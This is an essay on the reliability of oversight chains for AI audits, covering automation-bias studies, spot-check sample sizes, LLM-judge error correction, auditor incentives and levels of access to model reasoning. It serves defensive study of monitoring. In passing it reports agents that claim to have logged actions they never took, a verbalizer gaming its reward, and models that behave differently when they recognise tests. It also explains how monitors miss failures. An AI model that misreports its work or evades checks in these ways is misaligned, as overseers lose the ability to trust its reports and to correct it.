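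combined accuracy = (280 × 0.713 + 1,638 × 0.924) / 1,918 ≈ 0.893

The combination beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

They then tested whether the AI could help people rate the sentences on which its confidence was low. This looked doubtful because the AI was less accurate than they were on those sentences. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the sentences. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. One of the nine saw two complete arguments, one for the sentence's accuracy and one against it.

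| What the raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct (no clear change) |
| Overall verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
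| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% correct | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% correct | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

*Individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences in eight of the ten conditions. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from raters who saw nothing from the AI.*

Only the display with search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The exact gain is a little uncertain because the unassisted figures in the table average about 67% rather than 69.3%. The fuller displays helped raters more when the AI was right, but also led them into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. These mistakes are over-reliance in the strict sense, and they occurred even though the researchers had warned raters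 in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could mislead them.

Quoted evidence probably worked better because raters still had to reach their own verdict. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted sentences only by whether the AI's final verdict was right, so the quotations may also have been sound in many cases where the verdict was wrong. There were only about 110 sentences with wrong verdicts, too few to rule out a small harm.

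The researchers repeated the quoted-evidence condition with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining it with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy overall, with over a quarter fewer errors than the AI made alone.

It is less clear how much of this came from the assistance. The 89.3% for unassisted people came from an earlier round, and many of the assisted raters may have practised since then. In a third round, with the same pool of raters, the unassisted combination reached 90.3%, about halfway between the two earlier figures. That round had fewer ratings per sentence, so the comparison isn't exact.

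By the third round, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quoted evidence no longer measurably helped individuals on the 280 hard sentences. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now reduced their overall odds of a correct answer by about 27%. An organisation that tested its report format only once, on new staff, could therefore choose one that makes the same staff less accurate a few months later.

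The closest equivalent in an audit would be a report that quotes the relevant lines of a transcript and leaves the conclusion to the reader. That seems practical for a claim such as "the model deleted the file", but it would work less well for a claim about the model's intentions, which no quotation settles.

### Other tasks and other kinds of help

Combining people with AI worked at DeepMind because the fact-checker's confidence was informative and because people did better where it was unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), also led by Jain, tested the same approach on tasks involving expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority vote 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, a gain so small that the study had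 only about a 5% chance of detecting it.

The gain could have been larger. On 8.9% of the questions the AI was wrong and people were right, so someone who always knew whom to believe would have scored about 78%. But the AI's confidence didn't identify those questions. In the three tests about deception, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If the same is true of an AI auditor, people who review its least confident findings would be choosing what to check almost at random.

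Xu and colleagues also gave people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when the AI was wrong and most needed correcting, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because people did no worse than they had alone.

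In another version, the AI divided each question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain parts to people. This helped with several kinds of question, but not with deception. The smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but as in the sepsis teams, the overall question was left out, which here was whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

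Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people more time and access to outside sources. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

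GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers 74%, or 73% with the list. After roughly 16 hours of research each, the freelancers did about as well as if they had accepted every answer without checking it. Their research also made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the AI's answer. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a confirmed detail ought to change someone's mind:

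odds afterwards = odds before × P(detail checks out | answer right) / P(detail checks out | answer wrong)

Suppose a detail in an audit report checks out 95% of the time when the AI's conclusion is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. A reader who was 75% confident in the conclusion should be only 76% confident after the detail checks out. A report can contain dozens of accurate dates and quotations and still reach the wrong conclusion, so checking the easiest details may make the reader much too confident.

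Ten other people answered the same questions without seeing any AI answers, and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored close to the bottom. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but it is possible that seeing the AI's answer first held back the best researchers.

The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had the most participants, 2,784. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes it. Participants saw tables from company reports along with an emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and judged whether the figure was right. The researchers had supplied these figures themselves so they could control the errors.

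People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as an emission. Audit reports may have a similar problem, since a reader can spot a wrong date much more easily than a category that doesn't fit the behaviour. But Beck and colleagues didn't test a group without AI suggestions, so some of these errors may have been hard to see regardless of what people thought of the AI.

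They also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy barely changed. But when a missed problem is much worse than a false alarm, it is a mistake to make rejection harder than acceptance. An organisation does this if it requires a written justification for challenging a clean report but only a signature for accepting one.

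Across these studies, an AI's answers help people most when the answers are right, and people who see them rarely do better than the AI alone. The studies differ on how much harm a wrong answer does. Jain and colleagues found clear harm from the fuller displays, while Xu and colleagues found none from showing two answers. Beck and colleagues had no unassisted group, so they couldn't measure the harm.

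The results also differ on whether people benefit from seeing both sides. Opposing arguments made no clear difference in the DeepMind experiment. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a chatbot before answering. Those who first read its arguments for both answers did better when its original answer was wrong, though not better overall. In Xu and colleagues' study, people tended to settle on the first answer they saw and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

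Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to solve the problem. Beck and colleagues found no meaningful effect from a bonus for the most accurate participants. Some of the freelancers could earn $15 for each correct answer, but their research still made them more confident in the AI's mistakes. A person's attitude to AI may matter more. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, although the researchers didn't experimentally vary this attitude.

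Almost all these participants were online workers or freelancers, not professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, so experienced auditors may be more careful than these results suggest. But an executive reading an auditor's report is often outside their own field, and in that respect is more like the online workers than the experts.

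### Does a person at the end make the chain safe?

Companies and governments often answer doubts about AI oversight by promising that a person will make the final decision. There are good reasons to want this, since a person can take responsibility, refuse to approve a release and notice things that an AI overlooks. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, for example, people were better than the AI at recognising manipulation in conversations but worse at recognising technical threats.

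A person who sees only the final report is one more interpreter in the chain and can't recover problems that earlier interpreters missed. The person could refuse to trust any clean report, but that would stop sound models along with bad ones. The person adds safety mainly if they bring outside knowledge or look at something other than the report.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a stronger objection, that the job itself makes people worse at it. They argue that it happens in several steps:

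1. An AI agent asks for approval again and again, and its requests are usually fine, so people stop reading them closely. This is known as *approval fatigue*.
2. People do less of the underlying work themselves, so they gradually lose the skills they would need to recognise a mistake.
3. Developers treat approvals as a sign of success and use them to train the next version of the agent.
4. Tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to write more of them, and these are even harder to check.

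Automation researchers have long studied the early steps. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence about AI agents largely from studies of other kinds of automation and from programmers' accounts of their own work. They present the training loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

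The DeepMind raters got better with experience, but they were practising the task itself for a few hours, many of them without help, which is quite different from approving an AI's work every day for years. If anything, their improvement supports the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues that overseers should regularly do the underlying task without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise an action in the middle of a plan they can barely follow. This argument is convincing for live supervision but less so for audit reports, because an executive could spend a week on a report, although release schedules often prevent it.

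Explanations can increase misplaced trust, so better explanations may not solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues make this point while agreeing that better tools are necessary. The DeepMind results support them, since raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

Their remedies include breaks, rotating staff and making sure the person who approves a system doesn't benefit from its approval. Two others seem especially useful for audits. An organisation can plant known errors in the material that overseers review, to measure directly how many they catch. Overseers can also write down their own view before they see the AI's. Liu and Gao cite research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance.

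Before opening a report, an overseer could list the problems a competent audit should have looked for, then check which ones the report doesn't mention. This would at least address errors of omission, although none of these studies tested it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may dislike systems that slow them down in this way, and that managers could misuse records of how closely their staff review things.

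### The legal duty to guard against automation bias

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this concern into law. Article 14 requires *providers*, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

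Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between this duty and the causes of the problem. A provider controls the system's design and instructions, but the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the *deployer*, controls workload, time pressure and training, all of which affect automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could plausibly read the two articles together and extend the duty to deployers.

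Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. The experiments suggest that a notice would achieve little. The DeepMind raters saw several warnings and still relied too much on the fuller displays, and the freelancers knew that the AI was sometimes wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want courts to interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias. They acknowledge that a provider could instead encourage overseers to reject too many decisions, and that some of the harm from wrong rejections would fall on the people those decisions affect.

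The duty would be hard to enforce in any case. One bad decision rarely proves bias, since a careful person can make the same mistake. Showing a pattern would require many decisions, or an experiment that recreates the working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mostly on expert witnesses, who might look for signs such as overly quick approvals.

A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Suppose the provider of a hiring system promises that the system will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who accepts this result may have trusted the system too much, or may have judged with good reason that such small numbers aren't evidence of unfairness. It would be at least as hard to say what an overseer should have concluded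 from a report about a model's hidden motives.

The rules on high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to another firm, VdA. The high-risk category covers safety components of products and sensitive uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Even when the rules apply, they may not cover an executive who reads an AI auditor's report before releasing a general-purpose model.

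### Most experiments test one hop

Most of these studies showed one person one AI's output about a question with a known answer. None tested a person reading a report by an auditor who had relied on a tool. The DeepMind raters could open the web pages the AI had quoted, and Beck and colleagues' participants had the emissions table on the same screen. Someone reading about a verbalizer's findings may have only the auditor's paraphrase of a description that was partly confabulated.

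The most promising result, that quoted evidence helped people, may be the hardest to carry over to a longer chain, because a quotation reaches the last reader only if every interpreter before them preserves it. AI auditors also sometimes accept false results from their tools. A person may trust such a result more once an auditor has endorsed it, or may become more suspicious after learning how many interpreters were involved. We can't tell from the one-hop experiments which reaction is more common.

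Researchers could measure how many problems are lost at each step by extending the tests with planted behaviours. They would give an AI auditor a target model with a known problem and a tool that sometimes fails to detect it, then ask people to approve or reject the model based on the auditor's report. They would record what the tool found, what the auditor wrote and what each person decided. They would also need a group of people who judged the same models without the auditor, to tell over-reliance from a problem that was hard to see.

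## Checking a sample of reports against their sources

An organisation that relies on AI audits today can't wait for that experiment, but it can test its own reports with a *spot check*, which compares a sample of reports with the raw evidence behind them. It can use spot checks to estimate how often reports are wrong, so that readers know how far to trust the unchecked ones. This requires a random sample and works on any interpreter, including software. Spot checks can also deter careless or false reporting, because an auditor who expects a check has a reason to do the work properly. Deterrence works only if the checks are unpredictable, failing one has consequences, and the auditor minds being caught.

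### How many reports to check

Suppose a share b of a large batch of reports is bad, meaning that each contains an important claim that the raw evidence doesn't support. A report picked at random is good with probability 1 − b, and n such reports are all good with probability (1 − b)^n. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad report, the checker therefore needs

1 − (1 − b)^n ≥ 0.95, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − b).

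Checkers also miss some of the bad reports they read. If they recognise only a share s of the bad ones, the formula uses b × s instead of b.

| Share of reports that are bad | Sample if the checker recognises all of them | Sample if the checker recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

When bad reports are rare, the number of checks needed is about 3 / (b × s), so a checker who misses half the bad reports has to read twice as many reports as one who misses none. Checkers can miss more than half. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught at most a third of the planted faults. Small batches need somewhat fewer checks. If there are 100 reports and five are bad, 45 checks are enough.

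The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from a clean sample. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of AI agents on routine business tasks, such as closing a case with a note. On many tasks, the agents did no damage in eight runs, but the 95% interval for each task's true damage rate reached 37%. With 16 clean runs, it reached 21%. On another task, the agents did damage in four of 32 runs. If the true rate for that task is 12.5%, eight runs would show no damage about a third of the time.

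A checker who finds one bad report also learns little about how many there are. If the checker finds eight bad reports in a random sample of 200, the estimated share of bad reports is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. The interval is almost the same whether the 200 came from 2,000 reports or two million.

These figures assume that the reports fail independently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes the same assumption in its own calculations for audits of AI-written research. If one faulty tool produced the evidence for fifty reports, checking all fifty reveals much less than checking fifty reports that used different tools.

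### Rare failures and risk-weighted samples

Random samples are bad at finding the failures that overseers fear most. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents. If each incident was confined to one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. Staff would have had to read more than 250 million transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

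Reviewers can instead check more often where trouble seems likely. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading transcripts of runs that had tool errors or came close to a message limit. It also suggests reading transcripts of successful runs with suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found an unintended shortcut.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 reports are bad, and a warning sign of this kind picks out 500 reports that include 14 of the 20. A checker who has time for 200 could divide the work in several ways:

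| Where the 200 checks go | Bad reports in the sample, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.4 | 33% |
| All in the flagged group | 5.6 | Over 99% |
| 150 flagged, 50 unflagged | 4.2 | About 99% |

Sampling only the flagged group finds the largest number of bad reports, but it can't find any of the six bad ones outside it. It also overstates how common bad reports are, because they make up 2.8% of the flagged group but only 0.2% of the whole batch.

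Dividing the sample fixes the second problem, since the checker can weight each group's error rate by the group's size. It helps less with the first, because even if fifty reports from the unflagged group are all clean, the error rate there could be almost 6%, which would mean more than 500 reports with undetected errors. *Comprehension Audits* acknowledges that auditors need warning signs when failures are rare, but recommends choosing some audits at random, partly so that an organisation can track its failure rate over time.

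Many organisations check only the cases that a scanner has flagged. Suppose a scanner flags 60 of 1,000 transcripts and a reviewer confirms 54 of them. The scanner's flags are right 90% of the time, but its sensitivity, the share of real problems it catches, is unknown. If there were 54 real problems, it caught all of them, and if there were 540, it caught a tenth. Nobody can tell which without reading transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Anthropic's review of its misuse reports had this weakness.

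*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) dealt with this by sampling both the transcripts its scanner had flagged and those it had not. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to have people read 25 of each. They wanted 100 confirmed violations in total but had difficulty finding that many, so their estimates of sensitivity had wide intervals. For example, with 20 confirmed violations, a scanner that caught 18 could have a true sensitivity from about 68% to 99%.

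### What 97% agreement shows

In the study of test awareness, Anthropic's grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 texts from the verbalizer, which means they disagreed on five or six. If the 186 were a random sample of the texts the grader had to mark, the 95% interval for agreement is about 93% to 99%.

That is a fairly tight interval around a number that reveals little on its own. Suppose there were six disagreements, and that in all six the researchers saw awareness and the grader didn't. The grader's sensitivity would then depend entirely on how many texts showed awareness in the first place:

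| Texts that the researchers marked as aware | Texts that the grader caught | Agreement | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 87 | 97% | 94% |
| 20 | 14 | 97% | 70% |
| 6 | 0 | 97% | 0% |

The grader in the last row could be a program that always answers "not aware".

False alarms matter too, because one marked text out of 50 was enough to count a whole transcript as aware. If the grader wrongly and independently marked 3% of innocent texts, it would count 78% of innocent transcripts as aware. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found only two aware transcripts among 50 from ordinary coding work. For a rate that low, the grader could wrongly mark no more than about one innocent text in 1,200. Those 50 transcripts are therefore better evidence about the grader's false alarms than the 97% is, but they are not evidence about its misses.

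It helps to report the two kinds of error separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader by its sensitivity and its *specificity*, the share of negative cases that it correctly passes, and estimates both from a sample that people have also graded. These two numbers make it possible to correct the grader's raw count:

true rate = (marked rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

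If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95 marks 10% of texts, the corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.65, or 7.7%. The correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor, because the denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a grader can make different errors on different models. One set of corrections may therefore not fit both target models in a comparison.

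An AI judge can also agree closely with human grades and still have a bias that changes the result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves an interface's output, and the AI judge finds no measurable effect. The student grades 15 random outputs from each version without knowing which version they came from, and these grades agree well with the judge's, with a score of 0.83 out of 1. But the judge favours long answers, and the plain-writing mode makes answers shorter. The student can measure the average gap between the human scores and the judge's scores in the sample, then use it to correct the judge's scores on all the outputs. After this correction, the plain-writing mode turns out to help. The method works even though the judge is still biased, because the sample was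 random and the human grades were good.

A sample used to build a grader can't test it fairly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different grader to mark the reports of AI auditors. They graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs. They then kept the instructions unchanged when they used the grader on all the runs, which is good practice. But the grades match on those 22 reports partly because of the adjustments, so only a test on new reports would show how well the grader does on others.

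### Going back to the raw evidence

Checking a summary against the report it summarises tests only the summary-writer, though the check is appealing because both documents are short and readable. In the earlier example of a chain in series, the search tool caught 90% of problems, the auditor 80% and the summary-writer 90%. Out of 100 real problems, the tool misses ten, the auditor misses 18 of the remaining 90, and the summary-writer leaves out about seven of the remaining 72. Comparing the summaries with the auditor's reports can reveal only those seven, because the other 28 are missing from both documents.

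Within a transcript, the log of an agent's tool use is better evidence of what it did than the agent's own statements. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI agents, found an agent writing phrases such as "I've logged" when the tool log contained no matching action. In another test, an agent that gave financial advice was required to log every substantive discussion, which applied to 40 of 50 turns, but it used the logging tool only ten times. A checker who relied on an agent's statements could confirm a false report that the tool log would contradict. The separate checking step that helped AI auditors resist their tools' false assurances uses the same principle, but checks every claim instead of a sample.

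The direction of the check also matters. Tracing each claim in a report back to its source reveals distortions and confabulations, but not omissions, because an omitted finding leaves no claim to trace. To find omissions, the checker has to start from randomly chosen raw evidence, decide what a reader ought to know about it, and look for that in the final report. This takes much longer, and it is most important for clean reports.

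If there is enough time, the best check is to compare the final report directly with the raw evidence, because this can catch an error from any hop. The checker can then read the documents in between to find where the error entered. If there is too much raw evidence for that, the first hop is probably the best one to sample, because its errors carry into every later document and comparing those documents with each other won't reveal them. After that, it makes sense to sample the hop that seems to lose the most, which in the example is the auditor's.

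If the first interpreter is a verbalizer, sampling can test only its claims about the input text, and testing its claims about the model's reasoning still requires experiments.

### Supervision that nobody can predict

Suppose that skipping the careful part of an audit saves the auditor effort worth c. A check happens with probability p, it exposes the careless work with probability s, and exposure costs the auditor L. Careful work then pays if

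p × s × L > c.

If the organisation checks one report in five and recognises half of the careless ones, an auditor has to lose more than ten times as much from exposure as they gain from the effort saved. Surprise also matters in the formula, because an auditor who knows which reports the organisation will check faces a p of one for those and zero for the rest, and will be careful only with those.

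Economists used this idea to answer Williamson's claim that firms lose control with every added level. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, argued that the loss needn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is watching. In the model, as Mookherjee (2009) describes it in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, each employee decides what fraction of the week to work. With some probability, the employer learns the true fraction from a supervisor's report and pays only for that fraction. Otherwise the employer assumes full-time work and pays the full wage. Employees therefore work more when a check is more likely.

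An owner who supervises everyone alone can't grow the firm far, because each new worker makes the owner less likely to check any of the others. But the owner can hire supervisors, pay them the same wage as those workers, and check them with the same probability. The supervisors then put in as much effort as the workers did under the owner, and so do the people they supervise. The owner can repeat this at each new level. As long as the smallest version of the firm is profitable enough, profits grow without limit as the owner adds levels.

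The result changes if employees know exactly when someone is watching, because they then work only during those hours. Each hour of work at one level therefore takes an hour of supervision from the level above. The same is true at each level up to the owner, who has a fixed number of hours in the week. With random checks, one hour of a supervisor's time can keep several people working.

Mookherjee notes that the model assumes supervisors report honestly. Later models, beginning with Jean Tirole's in 1986, allow supervisors and workers to collude, such as when a worker bribes a supervisor to suppress evidence. Whether collusion limits a firm's size depends on how the model arranges supervision, but deterring it generally costs the owner something.

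Random checks have a more basic limit in a chain of reports, because they might not reduce the errors people make even when they try. Williamson had in mind errors of this kind, like the copying errors in Bartlett's experiments. Calvo and Wellisz explain losses that come from people not trying, which random checks could remove.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to submit yearly audits by private firms that they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, selected at random. The change had four parts:

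- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements. Other plants paid about 24,000, which was probably less than an honest audit cost.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these *back-checks* would happen but not where.
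- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

Near the end, the colleges also visited some plants under the old system. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors had put 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

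Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but some remained. Auditors still reported 39% of plants just under the particle limit, while the colleges found 14% there. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement. The plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

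The study can't show how much of this was due to the back-checks, because every plant in the new system got all the parts together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even a well-monitored auditor would have a reason to skip the measurements.

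The evidence on individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, although other things could have changed at the same time. After a surprise back-check at one plant under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately at other plants under that system, presumably because they now thought those plants might be checked too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors and back-checkers might collude over a longer period.

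An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor creates a similar conflict of interest, and spot checks alone probably wouldn't remove it. AI audits are easier to check in one respect, because the auditor and the checker can read the same stored transcript, whereas a plant's emissions can change between their visits.

### Paying raters to agree

Checking against raw evidence takes a lot of work, so organisations might prefer to compare auditors with each other. Economists use the term *peer prediction* for schemes that reward people according to how their reports match other people's. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares such schemes with spot checks, using students who grade each other's essays as its running example.

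If every other student grades carefully, a student who wants to agree with them should too. But the students can also agree by all grading on length, which takes no effort. A scheme that uses only the grades can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. Gao and colleagues proved that, for any scheme that doesn't require advance knowledge of how the raters' information is distributed, there are situations in which every rater does better if all of them take the shortcut.

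Their alternative ignores the other raters. With probability p, a trusted grader also marks the essay and the student's reward depends on agreeing with that grade. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. Careful work pays when

p ≥ cost of effort / (expected reward for careful work when checked − expected reward for the shortcut when checked).

In a simple pass/fail version, half of the essays deserve to pass. A careful student agrees with the trusted grade 80% of the time, and a student who judges by length agrees 55% of the time. If the effort of careful reading is equivalent to losing 0.05 of the reward for agreeing, checking 20% of essays is enough to offset this effort, since 0.05 / (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.2.

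Now suppose that unchecked students earn a reward for agreeing with each other instead of a fixed amount. Students who all judge by length always agree, while two careful students agree only 68% of the time because they sometimes make mistakes. Spot checks have to outweigh this advantage of the shortcut, so careful work leaves everyone better off only if the teacher checks about 65% of the essays. That is more than triple the number of trusted grades needed when unchecked students earn a fixed amount.

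Gao and colleagues proved the general version of this for every scheme of this type they knew of. The proof assumes that raters share a shortcut that takes no effort, and it measures cost by the number of checks, not the size of the rewards. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), which puts both approaches on one scale, points out that peer prediction could still save a lot of money where trusted answers are very expensive. In experiments with people, some groups reported honestly, but at least one settled on uninformative answers.

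AI auditors can share a shortcut without trying to save effort, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Rewarding them for agreement could then reinforce errors that were already correlated.

### Whether checks can deter an AI tool

The sampling calculations don't depend on motives, so they apply to a verbalizer as well as to a person. The deterrence results all concern someone who expects a check, cares about its consequences and can choose to work harder. A verbalizer or scanner with fixed weights does none of this. It makes the same kinds of error whether the organisation checks 1% of its output or all of it, so checks can measure its reliability but can't improve it.

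If developers use the results of checks to train an AI model, the training favours whatever satisfies the checker, which may differ from accuracy. Dingeto found this when a verbalizer earned its reward by repackaging sentences. If the checker misses half of all bad reports, the training will reward that half.

The effect on an AI auditor that acts as an agent is less certain. Telling it that someone may check its work might make it more careful, but none of these studies tested that. Some models do behave differently when they recognise a test, which resembles the version of Calvo and Wellisz's model in which employees know when someone is watching. An organisation can guard against this by sampling from ordinary work rather than staged tests, and only after the auditor has filed its reports, so that the auditor has no clue while working that a report will be checked.

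Incentives still affect the people who sell and use the tool. A company that sells a scanner may improve it if customers publish its error rate, and a team that must explain every failed check may stop using a bad verbalizer. As with the auditors in Gujarat, the effect depends on who pays and on what happens after a bad result. The error rate is valid only for the version of the tool that the organisation checked and the kind of model the tool was examining, so the organisation needs a new sample after each major update.

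## Access to the raw evidence

Spot checks work only if the checker can open the raw evidence. A developer's staff usually can, but regulators, customers and outside researchers often see only what the developer releases, which may be a summary of the model's reasoning or just its answer.

### Four levels of access

People use the phrase "the model's reasoning" for several things. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates them into four levels, ordered by how close they are to the model's computation. What an overseer can conclude at each level depends on what is missing there.

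| Level | What the overseer sees | What the overseer can conclude | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Activations and how they affect one another | Whether changing a particular internal state changes the answer | A readable account of what the state means |
| Raw trace | All the reasoning text the model wrote before answering | What the model wrote, including its doubts and changes of mind | Influences that the model never wrote down |
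| Processed trace | A summary or filtered version of that text | Roughly how the written reasoning went, if the summary is accurate | Hedges, dead ends and corrections |
| User-facing explanation | The explanation in an interface or report | What the model or its developer told the user | Anything that would make the explanation less clear or persuasive |

Suppose a model writes in its raw trace that a failed login could mean a wrong password or an expired account, that it can't tell which, and that it will assume the account expired. A summary might read "the model identified an expired account." An overseer who saw only the summary would probably think the model had checked, but the trace shows that it guessed. Li and colleagues warn that summaries may lose hedges like this one and make reasoning look more coherent than it was. They didn't measure the loss, since they worked only with activations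 and raw traces, but Hu's summarizers lost warnings in much the same way.

Access to a deeper level doesn't always reveal more. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B, a small open model, look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They tried to tell from its activations whether its reasoning included certain steps, such as tracing where data goes. This worked well, but a simple classifier that read only the text did about as well. The activations were more useful when the researchers altered them, a test they couldn't have run with the text alone. Removing a direction associated with identifying flaws changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The difference was only borderline significant.

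Li and colleagues want researchers to state which level they examined and which links between computation, trace, answer and monitor they tested. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant that sometimes defers to false claims attributed to experts. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 answers in a small test, so the university can use it to flag similar cases. But nobody has shown that the trace matches the computation, so the university shouldn't present the trace to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answers.

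### What readers of the answer miss

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much evidence the raw trace adds to the answer. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints added, such as a claim that a professor favoured a wrong option or a reference to a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to. Young searched the reasoning and the answer in each of these cases for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

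| Where the hint is mentioned | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
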